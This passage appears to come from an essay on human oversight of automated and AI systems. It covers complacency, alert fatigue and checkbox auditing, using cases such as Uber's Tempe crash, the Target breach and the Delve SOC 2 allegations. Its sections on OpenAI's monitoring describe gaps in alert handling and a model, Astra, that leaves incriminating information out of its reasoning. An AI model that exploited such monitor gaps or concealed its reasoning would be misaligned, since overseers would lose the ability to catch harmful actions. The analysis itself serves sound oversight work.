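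Participants seem to have paid closer attention only briefly after a visible failure. When a silent defect came straight after a task with failing checks, they resolved 12 of 24 (50 per cent). When a correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9.1 per cent). If this pattern is real, a single success is enough to make people relax again. Dissanayake and colleagues call the effect suggestive, which seems right. The second figure comes from just six participants, and one or two more detections would have changed it considerably. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one.

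The participants were programmers aged 19 to 35, not governance staff, and they worked on small laboratory tasks. A third of the agent's initial solutions had silent defects, which is probably far more than a company would see in practice. People tend to miss rare faults more often than common ones. But an overseer at a company may have days to investigate and a career at stake. The study doesn't estimate how many defects a head of claims would miss, but it shows that people can do extra checks, feel sure of the result and still miss a fault that the automated checks passed.

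### When it makes sense not to check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people monitor machines, objected to the idea of complacency in 2000. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design. Someone with several things to monitor cannot watch them all at once, and it can be rational to check a system infrequently if it rarely fails. Even a person who divides her attention perfectly will therefore miss some failures.

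*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tested this idea by calculating the most efficient way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and comparing this with how participants in an earlier experiment had behaved. Those with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so.

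The definition of complacency leaves room for this objection, because it refers to the checking that the risk warrants. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much that is. Let *p* be the probability that a decision contains a fault, *d* the probability that a review detects the fault, *L* the loss that detection would prevent, and *c* the cost of the review. On average a review saves *p* × *d* × *L*, so it is worth doing only if

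*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a review costs $50 and detects 40 per cent of faults, about the rate at which programmers resolved silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*. If a fault costs $10,000, a review saves money on average only if the probability of a fault exceeds 50 ÷ (0.4 × 10,000), or 1.25 per cent. If a fault costs $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.0125 per cent.

Suppose the insurer's old model handled only small claims. It made a mistake in one decision in 200, and each mistake cost $10,000. Reviewing a decision saved $20 on average but cost $50, so the head of claims sensibly stopped reviewing them. The new model makes a mistake in only one decision in 1,000. Because it is so capable, the company lets it settle large commercial claims, where a mistake costs $1 million. A review now saves $400 on average, so the head of claims should review every decision, even though the new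 model makes mistakes one-fifth as often as the old one.

Her daily experience will suggest the opposite. She sees fewer mistakes than before, so a habit that was right for the weak model looks even better for the capable one. She also cannot easily learn from a clean record that it is safe to stop. If 1.25 per cent of decisions had faults, 600 reviews would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one, so 600 clean reviews are good evidence that the fault rate is lower. She would need 60,000 clean reviews, which would cost $3 million, for equally good evidence that the rate is below 0.0125 per cent.

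The result also depends on how many faults the review detects. If the capable model's faults are so subtle that a review detects only 4 per cent of them, the review saves an average of $40 per decision, less than the $50 it costs. Without the review, the company still loses an average of $1,000 per decision to faults, so it should look for a better review or give the model less authority. The loss is usually the hardest number to estimate, particularly for harms that have never happened.

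Moray and Inagaki are right that a missed fault does not prove complacency. An investigator also has to show that checking would have been worth the effort, given what the overseer could have known at the time. Some of the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues may have had good reason not to check. One said that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to need as much effort. But a person who deliberately skips a check should be unsure whether the work is right, and most of the programmers who missed a defect were confident that it was.

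Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 paper Aerossurance discusses, proposed replacing "complacency" with a distinction between not perceiving a risk and knowingly accepting it. The confidence ratings suggest that many of the programmers did not perceive the risk. An employer may be able to influence someone who knowingly accepts a risk by raising the stakes or setting a clear rule, but someone who sees no risk has no reason to change.

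### The Uber test car

An organisation that stops checking its overseers can also be called complacent. On 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat, who was there to watch the road and take over if necessary, was streaming a television show on her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and did not predict her path. The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to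 four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down.

The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had travelled it about 50,000 times. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and noted that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish why she was distracted. The NTSB also described her behaviour as deliberate, and someone with a dull job might watch television however well the car drove. In the laboratory, people whose only task was monitoring did it well, but their sessions lasted half an hour and the experimenters had chosen their tasks, whereas the operator gave herself a second task.

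The evidence about the company is firmer. Uber had a camera pointing at the operator in each car, but supervisors told the NTSB they rarely reviewed the videos. Spot checks usually happened only after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had watched this operator's recordings before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had earned a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

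Uber had reason to know that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against phone use, retraining nine and dismissing nine. Reviewing more videos would have cost little. If the operator's earlier trips resembled the last one, a supervisor who checked five random moments from them would have had a nearly 90% chance of seeing her look down at least once. With a human life at stake, it's hard to think of values for *p*, *d*, *L* and *c* that would justify not watching the videos.

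Uber's other decisions had made the operator's attention more important. It had replaced its crews of two with a single operator. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the crash. Uber's software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. The company relied on the operator to act in an emergency, and hardly ever checked whether she was watching the road.

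The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and traced both to a poor safety culture. Moray and Inagaki's complaint about blaming the operator applies more to the first finding than to the others. An insurer could be in the same position as Uber if its software records whether the head of claims opens the log before she approves an update, but nobody looks at the record.

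After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. Skitka found that a second crew member made no difference to the number of errors, but her co-pilots' job was to watch the instruments, while a second person in a test car can also watch the first operator.

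## Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a declining response to warnings after many have been false or unimportant. Complacency, by contrast, sets in when a system rarely fails and its overseer has little to react to. At the imaginary insurer, the monitor stops 140 of the assistant's replies in a week, and 100 of them are harmless. An adjuster who has released harmless replies all morning may release the next one after a glance, even if it promises money that the policy does not cover.

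A remedy for complacency can make alert fatigue worse. If the insurer makes its monitor more sensitive, staff will see more of the assistant's mistakes but also many more false alarms. A company can have both problems at once if its adjusters get too many warnings and its head of claims gets too few.

The evidence that applies most closely to AI oversight comes from security operations centres, whose staff watch company networks for attacks. Like people who oversee AI agents, they rely on software to pick out a few harmful events from a huge number of ordinary ones.

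### From detection rule to escalation

An alert starts with a rule that someone on the security team writes to detect a particular activity, such as one computer probing many others. Software tests the rule against records from firewalls, servers and laptops, which a central platform collects. The platform also combines related warnings. An analyst then triages the alerts, which means deciding whether each one is real and how urgent it is. To do this, she finds out which computer set off the alert, what that computer is used for, what else it has been doing and whether anyone has changed it recently.

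If the alert looks serious, the analyst follows a playbook, which lists the steps for each kind of event, and escalates the case to a senior colleague. If the alert is harmless, she closes it, and the team may later adjust the rule. Some centres monitor other companies' networks and can only notify the customer, who decides what to shut down. Such teams typically have two to ten people and mostly work around the clock (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 2026).

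Triage depends on knowledge that the alert does not contain. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), one analyst describes a huge surge of unusual network traffic. The traffic came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about, and the networking team at the next desks could not explain it either.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company's AI agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 99 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. On an average day it raises 9.9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 1 per cent. At five minutes each, the alerts would take about 84 hours to read, which is a full day's work for ten or eleven people.

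Someone who hears that the monitor is right 99 per cent of the time may expect most of its alerts to be real. This mistake is the base-rate fallacy, in which people neglect how rare the thing they are looking for is. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to the detection of network intrusions in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) takes it up again. If *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches and *f* the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags, then

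precision = *h* × *t* ÷ (*h* × *t* + (1 − *h*) × *f*).

When harm is rare, catching more of it hardly changes the proportion of alerts that are false. A monitor that caught all 10 harmful actions would still raise about 1,000 false alerts. Reducing the share of harmless actions it flags from 1 to 0.1 per cent would leave about 110 alerts, which would take nine hours to read, and only 9 per cent of them would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 10,000, which is about as rare as the harm itself.

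A company might achieve this with a better monitor. It can also raise the threshold of the one it has, at the price of more misses. Suppose that a higher threshold cuts false flags to 0.1 per cent and the catch rate to 80 per cent:

| | Original monitor | Better monitor | Original monitor, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 99% | 99% | 80% |
| Harmless actions flagged | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
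| Alerts per day | 1,010 | 110 | 108 |
| Precision | 1% | 9% | 7% |
| Hours of reading per day | 84 | 9 | 9 |
| Harmful actions missed in 30 days | 3 | 3 | 60 |

The higher threshold misses 20 times as many harmful actions, but it can still help a small team catch more of them. A company with two analysts has 16 hours of reading time a day, enough for 192 alerts. If they pick at random from the original 1,010, they will open about two of the ten real ones. With the higher threshold, they can read every alert, including all eight real ones. In practice, software ranks the queue, so the analysts would do better than chance with the original threshold. The table also doesn't show that the harmful actions missed by the higher threshold may be the ones that an agent disguised best.

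An alert can be worth reading even when precision is low. A review is worthwhile if *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is now the precision, *d* is the chance that the analyst recognises a real problem, *L* is the loss avoided if she does, and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose that five minutes of an analyst's time costs $5 and that she recognises 80 per cent of the real problems she looks at. Even at 1 per cent precision, reading every alert pays if a harmful action costs the company more than $625. A company that leaves such alerts unread probably has too few analysts. Fatigue reduces *d*. If tired analysts recognised only 8 per cent of real problems, the break-even loss would rise to $6,250, and reading the alerts would look less worthwhile because the analysts were missing more problems.

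### What security analysts report

Real systems can be about as imprecise as the imaginary one. *Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that intrusion detection systems often have false alarm rates above 95 per cent, which leaves analysts with hundreds or thousands of false alarms to evaluate. It cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common, but notes that few researchers have run controlled experiments with security analysts.

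Most of what is known about analysts comes from surveys and interviews. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. One respondent estimated that one alert in 100 was a real threat, while another estimated one in four, so the burden varies widely.

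The paper takes its title from a lead analyst who said that 99 per cent of the alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them." In the interviews, however, analysts distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security has happened, from what one of them called benign triggers. In these cases, the software correctly detects what its rule describes, but there is a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java that attackers could exploit works perfectly but produces many alerts, because many companies knowingly run old versions. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99 per cent were benign triggers.

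Another customer sells a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale sets off an alert because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database. The analysts could not switch off the rule, even though it was a poor one.

A team can reduce false alarms by writing a better rule, but to reduce benign triggers it has to give the software more information about the business or persuade the business to update Java. The old version of Java is still a weakness even if the company has decided to tolerate it, and an analyst who has closed a hundred such alerts may close the one that accompanies an attack.

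The distinction may also help explain why Kokulu and colleagues reported in 2019, contrary to the survey, that practitioners did not regard false positives as a significant problem. Analysts who use the term only for faulty detection may see few false positives and still spend their days closing alerts.

Some of the pressure comes from employers and customers. Some centres assess analysts by the number of cases they close, which rewards speed. An engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts at firms serving outside customers are afraid not to pass an alert on. Passing alerts on protects the analyst but leaves the customer with more doubtful warnings. The researchers reached their participants through senior managers and did not measure how well anyone responded to alerts, so the interviews are better evidence of the conditions for alert fatigue than of its effects.

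One way to shorten the queue is to add exclusions, which tell the software to ignore a certain computer, program or pattern. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. Each one stops nuisance alerts but also hides any later attack that matches it.

Writing a safe exclusion requires knowing why the alert went off. To test whether analysts know this, Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre six cases from the centre's own records. In one, the company's own server had set off 15 alerts by running a scheduled scan of the network for weaknesses. In another, security software had quarantined an infected file. The analysts had to decide whether each case was a true or false alarm and explain their answer in their own words.

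Participants' decisions were correct in 83 per cent of cases, but only 39 per cent of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence was associated with better explanations. Some participants complained of missing information, although they had the tools they needed to find it.

If only 1 per cent of the alerts in a queue are real, an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 99 per cent of the time. A manager who looks only at decisions learns little about what the analysts understand. An analyst who dismisses the scheduled scan as a network glitch makes the right decision, but may dismiss an intruder's scan the following week for the same reason. The study shows that experienced people can clear alerts correctly with only a weak grasp of what happened. Endsley calls this kind of understanding comprehension, a level of situational awareness.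 The study covers only one centre, and its six cases are too few to cause fatigue, so it cannot show that fatigue caused the poor explanations.

### The Target breach

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, although its security software had raised alerts. The Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff compiled the main official account, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), largely from press reports and experts' analyses.

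The thieves entered Target's network on 12 November with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By 30 November they had infected most of the company's tills, and that day they also installed a program to send the card data out of the network. FireEye, a tool that detects malicious software, reportedly raised an urgent alert that day and another around 2 December, when the thieves installed updated versions of the program and the data began to leave. Target's antivirus software had also detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November. But Target's executives testified that they learned of the breach only on 12 December, from the US Justice Department.

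FireEye had labelled the threat "malware.binary", a generic name with no mention of card data or tills. The committee's staff suggested that analysts could have taken the alert for a false positive if the system raised alarms frequently, but did not establish that it had. FireEye could also have deleted the program automatically, but Target's security team had not allowed it to. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, such restrictions are common because most centres have seen so many false positives that they will not let software make decisions that might disrupt the business. False alarms can therefore weaken automatic defences as well as analysts' responses.

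Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, told the committee in his *Written Testimony* (2014) that the company logged more than a billion activities on an average day. Software narrowed these to a few hundred events for the security operations centre, where staff opened dozens of cases for further assessment. Some of the thieves' activity reached analysts, who evaluated it. Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms* quotes a company spokeswoman as saying the team decided the activity "did not warrant immediate follow up."

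Analysts examined at least some of the evidence and misjudged it. Fatigue can cause such a mistake, but so can a vague label or a lack of context. The official accounts do not include how many of the daily events were false alarms, how many analysts shared them or how long they spent on each. Target clearly failed to act on warnings, and alert fatigue may have been a reason. In September 2013, two months before the thieves broke in, the company's systems had been certified as meeting the card industry's security standard, which had about 300 requirements.

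### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's responders made a similar judgement on 27 June 2026, when they advised that a hacking test could continue despite an alert. The company's monitors now page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In August it was also developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page. It eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

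In an ordinary security operations centre, an unresolved alert doesn't stop the activity that triggered it. Under OpenAI's rule it does, so overload should lead to halted research rather than a missed attack. This is a considerable improvement, but only if staff follow the rule when they are tired. Every pause interrupts colleagues' work, which gives responders a reason to dismiss an alert as false on weak evidence.

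The rule also gives an agent more time than its name suggests. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then have 30 minutes to decide. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after detection even if everyone meets their targets.

Such a rule can work for a handful of severe alerts a day, but not for everything that a sensitive monitor flags. Proving that something is harmless takes longer than glancing at it, so suppose that each alert takes the full 30 minutes and that one responder is on duty at a time. If alerts arrive at random, the chance that another arrives before the responder has finished is 4 per cent at two alerts a day, 19 per cent at ten, and 63 per cent at 48. The 110 alerts a day from the better monitor in the table would keep more than two responders busy around the clock, and 1,010 would require about 21.

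OpenAI's earlier experience suggests that the most severe alerts could be rare. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that a monitor had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, or records of what internal coding agents did, without finding real cases of sabotage or scheming. If real cases are that rare, nearly every top-level page would be a false alarm. A monitor that wrongly gave its highest rating to one in every 100,000 trajectories would page staff 100 times in ten million trajectories. Staff could handle 100 pages over several months, but not in a day.

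Since July, however, OpenAI has required monitoring of training and tests for its most capable models, and these may involve alarming behaviour by design. If a test instructs an agent to attack a computer, an alert about the attack is accurate but harmless, like the alerts about old versions of Java. If responders count such alerts as false positives, they may again accept "this is a hacking test" as a sufficient explanation, as they did on 27 June. Otherwise, they will have to pause hacking tests constantly.

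Customers who run agents face a milder version of the problem. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers that a flag means an agent's actions need review, not that the agent disobeyed its instructions, and warns that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. For long tasks, OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a session and ask the user to review it. The user can resume the work if the alarm was false, but the user also wants the task finished and may have no written procedure or senior colleague to consult.

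### Letting AI do the triage

OpenAI does not send every anomaly straight to its staff. According to SecurityWeek, classifiers inspect a model's internal activity and pass anomalies to AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use for signs of data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour or attempts to get round safeguards. An investigator can then page staff, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

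Such triage can greatly shorten a queue. Suppose an investigator reads the original monitor's 1,010 daily alerts and dismisses 95 per cent of the false ones, but also 5 per cent of the real ones. About 59 alerts remain, 16 per cent of them real. People can read these in five hours, instead of the 84 needed for all 1,010, but the company misses one real alert every two days.

Whether AI review of alerts leaves people knowing less depends on what they would have read otherwise. Two analysts facing 1,010 alerts would have left more than 800 unopened, and having an AI system read those and record its reasons is better than nobody reading them. Software may also detect incidents that people do not report. According to AiNews, OpenAI's monitor identified every incident that staff had escalated and others they had not.

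But the investigator could dismiss a problem that a classifier correctly detected from the model's internal activity, because the model's written reasoning looks innocent. Astra's greater tendency to leave incriminating information out of its reasoning makes this error more plausible. The investigator also examines what the model did with its tools, so innocent-looking reasoning would not always be enough to mislead it.

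People who see only the selected alerts also see less normal activity. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 17 of 20 practitioners agreed that they need to keep up with the state of the network to judge whether an alert is accurate, and nobody disagreed. Analysts learn some of this by investigating events that turn out to be harmless, and AI triage removes most of those events from their work.

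Having a person check a sample of the dismissed alerts is a weak safeguard when very few of them are real. In the example, the investigator dismisses about 950 alerts a day, and on average one real alert is among them every two days. An analyst who checked 20 dismissals at random every day would find a wrong one about once in three months. By then she would have read about 1,900 correct dismissals, and a record like that leads people to stop checking.

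## Checkbox auditing

Checkbox auditing establishes that the required records exist without establishing that the risk is controlled. For example, a company could make its analyst sign a form each day to confirm that she has checked her 20 dismissed alerts. At the end of the year, an auditor would count the forms, find none missing and conclude that the company supervises its AI triage, even if the analyst had stopped reading the alerts in March and kept signing.

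### How records come to stand for control

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, explained how sensible people end up working like this. In the 1980s and 1990s, Britain extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. An auditor who visits a hospital usually cannot judge the surgery, so she checks whether the hospital has a procedure for reviewing it and whether the paperwork shows that staff follow that procedure. Power called this the "control of control".

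To pass such an audit, the hospital has to write down its procedures, name the people responsible and keep signed records. Outsiders see only the records, so they come to treat the records as the control itself. Power described two ways this goes wrong. In decoupling, a compliance department produces the paperwork while everyone else works as before. In colonisation, staff change their work to suit the audit and may neglect whatever is hard to document.

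Power's book interprets British institutions and does not measure how often either thing happens. But his account fits automated gates well, because software needs records to be even more standardised than an accountant does. An accountant who opens a test report may notice that it is nonsense, but the insurer's documentation check confirms only that the file exists and has a recent date.

### Forged, irrelevant and unread evidence

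An update at the insurer could pass that check while the risk remained uncontrolled for three quite different reasons.

A data scientist in a hurry might copy the last test report, change the date and file it without running the test again. To expose the forgery, someone would have to ask for the model's raw answers or repeat part of the test.

The bias test is genuine, but it compared only age groups, so it is irrelevant to the flood problem. Authenticating the evidence would not reveal this fault, because the evidence is authentic. Someone has to ask which harms the test could not detect.

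The log of wrong answers is accurate and relevant, but the head of claims has not opened it. The insurer needs to give her time and a reason to read it.

Public discussion of checkbox auditing tends to confuse these cases, and companies then buy the wrong remedy. If an insurer's test checks for the wrong problem, adding digital signatures to its test reports in response to a forgery will only prove that it ran the test.

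### What a SOC 2 report attests

The most widely discussed recent case of alleged checkbox auditing concerns SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) reports, which software companies usually need before they can sell to large businesses. In these reports, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over its customers' data, under standards set by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The controls can concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers their design on a particular date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

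In IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the security adviser Jeff Brown points out that a SOC 2 Type II report was never meant to guarantee security, because it covers only specified controls over a limited period. It covers even less of what an overseer of AI needs to know. For example, a company with a flawless report could still have a chatbot that rejects every flood claim.

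In *Delve into compliance theatre*, the software writer Patrick McKenzie says that an auditor judges whether a company's controls suit its risks, and then tests whether the company does what it claims. For example, if a company claims to recover the laptop of everyone who leaves, the auditor asks how many people left during the period. If the answer is 117, she picks nine of them from the list and asks when each laptop came back. McKenzie writes that the company's staff often go silent at this question and then message each other in alarm on Slack.

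A random sample of nine laptops is enough to test the company's claim that it recovers them all. If 12 of the 117 were missing, the sample would have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them. With 30 missing, the chance would be 94 per cent. The company also learns something about its laptop recovery that it would not learn by writing "we recover all laptops" in a policy.

Clients used to send auditors dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Compliance software can instead connect to the client's systems and pull the evidence into a dashboard that updates in real time, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026). The software might, for example, read the settings of every employee's account and list those without two-step login. That is better evidence than a screenshot of one account the client chose. The software still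 has to rely on documents people upload for controls that leave no trace in a computer system, such as a board's discussion of risk.

Most sellers of this software are not accounting firms, so they cannot issue the opinion. Some refer customers to networks of accountants they have built. In the same February 2026 article, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman complained of reports that are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it." Schellman competes with firms that produce cheap reports, but O'Brien made the complaint before the scandal that made it famous.

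### The Delve affair

MIT dropouts Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded the compliance software company Delve in 2023. It went through the start-up programme Y Combinator and reached a valuation of $300 million. In late December 2025, hundreds of its customers received an anonymous email claiming that a public spreadsheet linked to their confidential audit reports, and that Delve, not the auditors, was writing the reports. In March 2026, a customer using the pseudonym DeepDelver published *Delve* (2026), a long analysis of the leaked files.

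DeepDelver found the same clumsy sentence about security software in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. The 494 included 259 Type II reports, for which an auditor has to test each control and describe the result. DeepDelver alleges that the tests and results were identical in all 259. Every one stated that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because "there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing. Every one also stated that no customer had left during the period and that there had been no significant change in staff or responsibilities.

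Even if each company had a 99 per cent chance of losing no customers in three months, which is generous, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about 7 per cent. If each had a 90 per cent chance, it would be roughly one in 700 billion.

DeepDelver's most serious allegation is that some drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and favourable conclusion while the spaces for the customer to describe its business were still blank. The spreadsheet also contained test entries, including one for a company called "g", and DeepDelver found that the draft for "g" had its own "Independent Service Auditor's Report".

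DeepDelver also alleges that Delve gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, a risk assessment with ten default risks, and a public page that listed security measures before the customer had done any work.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company fakes evidence or issues reports. Delve says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that shared wording is normal when companies adopt the same standard controls, and that its minutes and policies are templates for customers to edit. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik blames the affair on an attacker who he says bought Delve's service under false pretences, stole data and used it in a smear campaign. He accuses DeepDelver of fabricating claims and taking screenshots out of context.

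Delve's defence explains the similar wording better than the identical test results. Two companies with the same list of controls will naturally describe them in similar words, but they are much less likely to have identical test results, because the results are supposed to depend on what the auditor found. Delve says that the customer receives a draft to edit and that "next" the auditors test the controls. If the drafts contained results, as DeepDelver alleges, someone wrote them before the tests took place.

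However, these were drafts, and an auditor could have discarded the prepared text, done the work properly and written new conclusions. The best way to find out would be to compare the drafts with the signed reports and with the auditors' working papers, which the public cannot see.

Some facts are not in dispute. After the December email, Kaushik told customers that human error had made public a document linking to draft audit reports. Delve has apologised for falling "short of the standard we hold ourselves to", removed some audit firms from its network, halted all automation that interacts with auditors' work and offered customers free new audits. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Y Combinator has removed Delve from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways".

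None of this proves fraud. Clarence Chio runs a company that checks vendors' risks and could gain from distrust of SOC 2, but in May his *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) still described the allegations as unproven.

The accounting profession responded without naming Delve. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), the AICPA told the accountants who review other firms' work that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough to judge a firm. Where the risk looks high, they should compare several files, often about five. If risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across clients because the auditor did not consider each client's risks, the work fails to meet professional standards. Comparing files is a good check for both forged and thoughtless evidence, because a template can look convincing when read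 alone.

### Automation or fraud?

If DeepDelver is right, the main lesson is about fraud. A person can invent a board meeting with a word processor, and an auditor who signs conclusions without testing them is acting dishonestly whether a program or a clerk drafted them. DeepDelver also complains that Delve automated too little, saying that most of its connections to other systems were forms for uploading screenshots by hand. Delve claims more than 120 automated integrations. Software that read customers' settings directly would have made false claims harder to sustain.

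Automation matters more to how many reports are produced and how they are read. One template can produce hundreds of reports at almost no extra cost. McKenzie describes purchasing software that requires a SOC 2 report from each supplier before the supplier can be paid. Such software recently requested one from his own company, and he doubts that anyone who hired him knew it would. The software checks that a report exists. If software also wrote the report, the report could pass from supplier to customer without anyone having compared it with the supplier's security.

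The accounting firm AAFCPAs (2026) advises readers to be wary of reports with no exceptions, because most organisations have some, though an automated gate is likely to favour such reports.

DeepDelver's company knew that the ready-made policies described measures it did not have, but adopted them anyway because it had no time to rewrite them. A newcomer who clicked "accept" on ten default risks might not know about such gaps, because she would have missed the chance to discover them by listing her own company's risks. Automation could plausibly reduce understanding in this way, but the evidence is one anonymous customer's account, and nobody compared what customers knew with and without the software.

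### The Nimrod safety case

People can also treat a document as paperwork without forging anything, even when it is meant to make them think. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the British government, and his *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that escaped fuel had most likely touched a hot air pipe.

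Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence prepared a safety case for the aircraft. A safety case, unlike a checklist, has to include an argument for its conclusion. Haddon-Cave found that a proper safety case would have identified the danger from the pipe, and that the team had missed the best chance to prevent the accident.

Haddon-Cave traced the failure of the Nimrod safety case to a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. When everyone takes the conclusion for granted, writing the argument becomes a chore. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose the scale of this when it handed over the work. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, supported the safety case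 without reading BAE Systems' reports.

In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, and that a model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use and then to release. The *Nimrod Review* gives a reason to examine how the company uses safety cases before taking comfort in their existence. An AI developer could make a similar "safe anyway" assumption about a new model because it released the previous one without disaster. That inference is weaker than it was for the Nimrod, because the new model differs from the old one and is usually more capable.

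Two differences favour OpenAI. It paused work on Astra when it could say only that the model might have reached a dangerous level, which suggests that it was not assuming the model was safe. People also write the safety case for a new model before years of success have made them comfortable. Outsiders could learn a good deal from how often a review changes a safety case or delays a release. If no case ever failed, either all the models would be safe or the reviewers would be approving cases without properly examining them.

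Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases were worth having. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to remind writers to look for danger instead of assembling proof of safety. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the aircraft.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires a yearly independent bias audit of certain automated tools that employers use to screen candidates. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

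The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 34 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 34 ÷ 40, or 0.85. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. The law also does not require auditors to test for discrimination by age or disability, or to check whether the people selected do the job well, so an honest audit can be irrelevant to an applicant's complaint.

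For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. The researchers used the term "null compliance" for cases where an applicant who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring it.

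New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools did not reach the right place.

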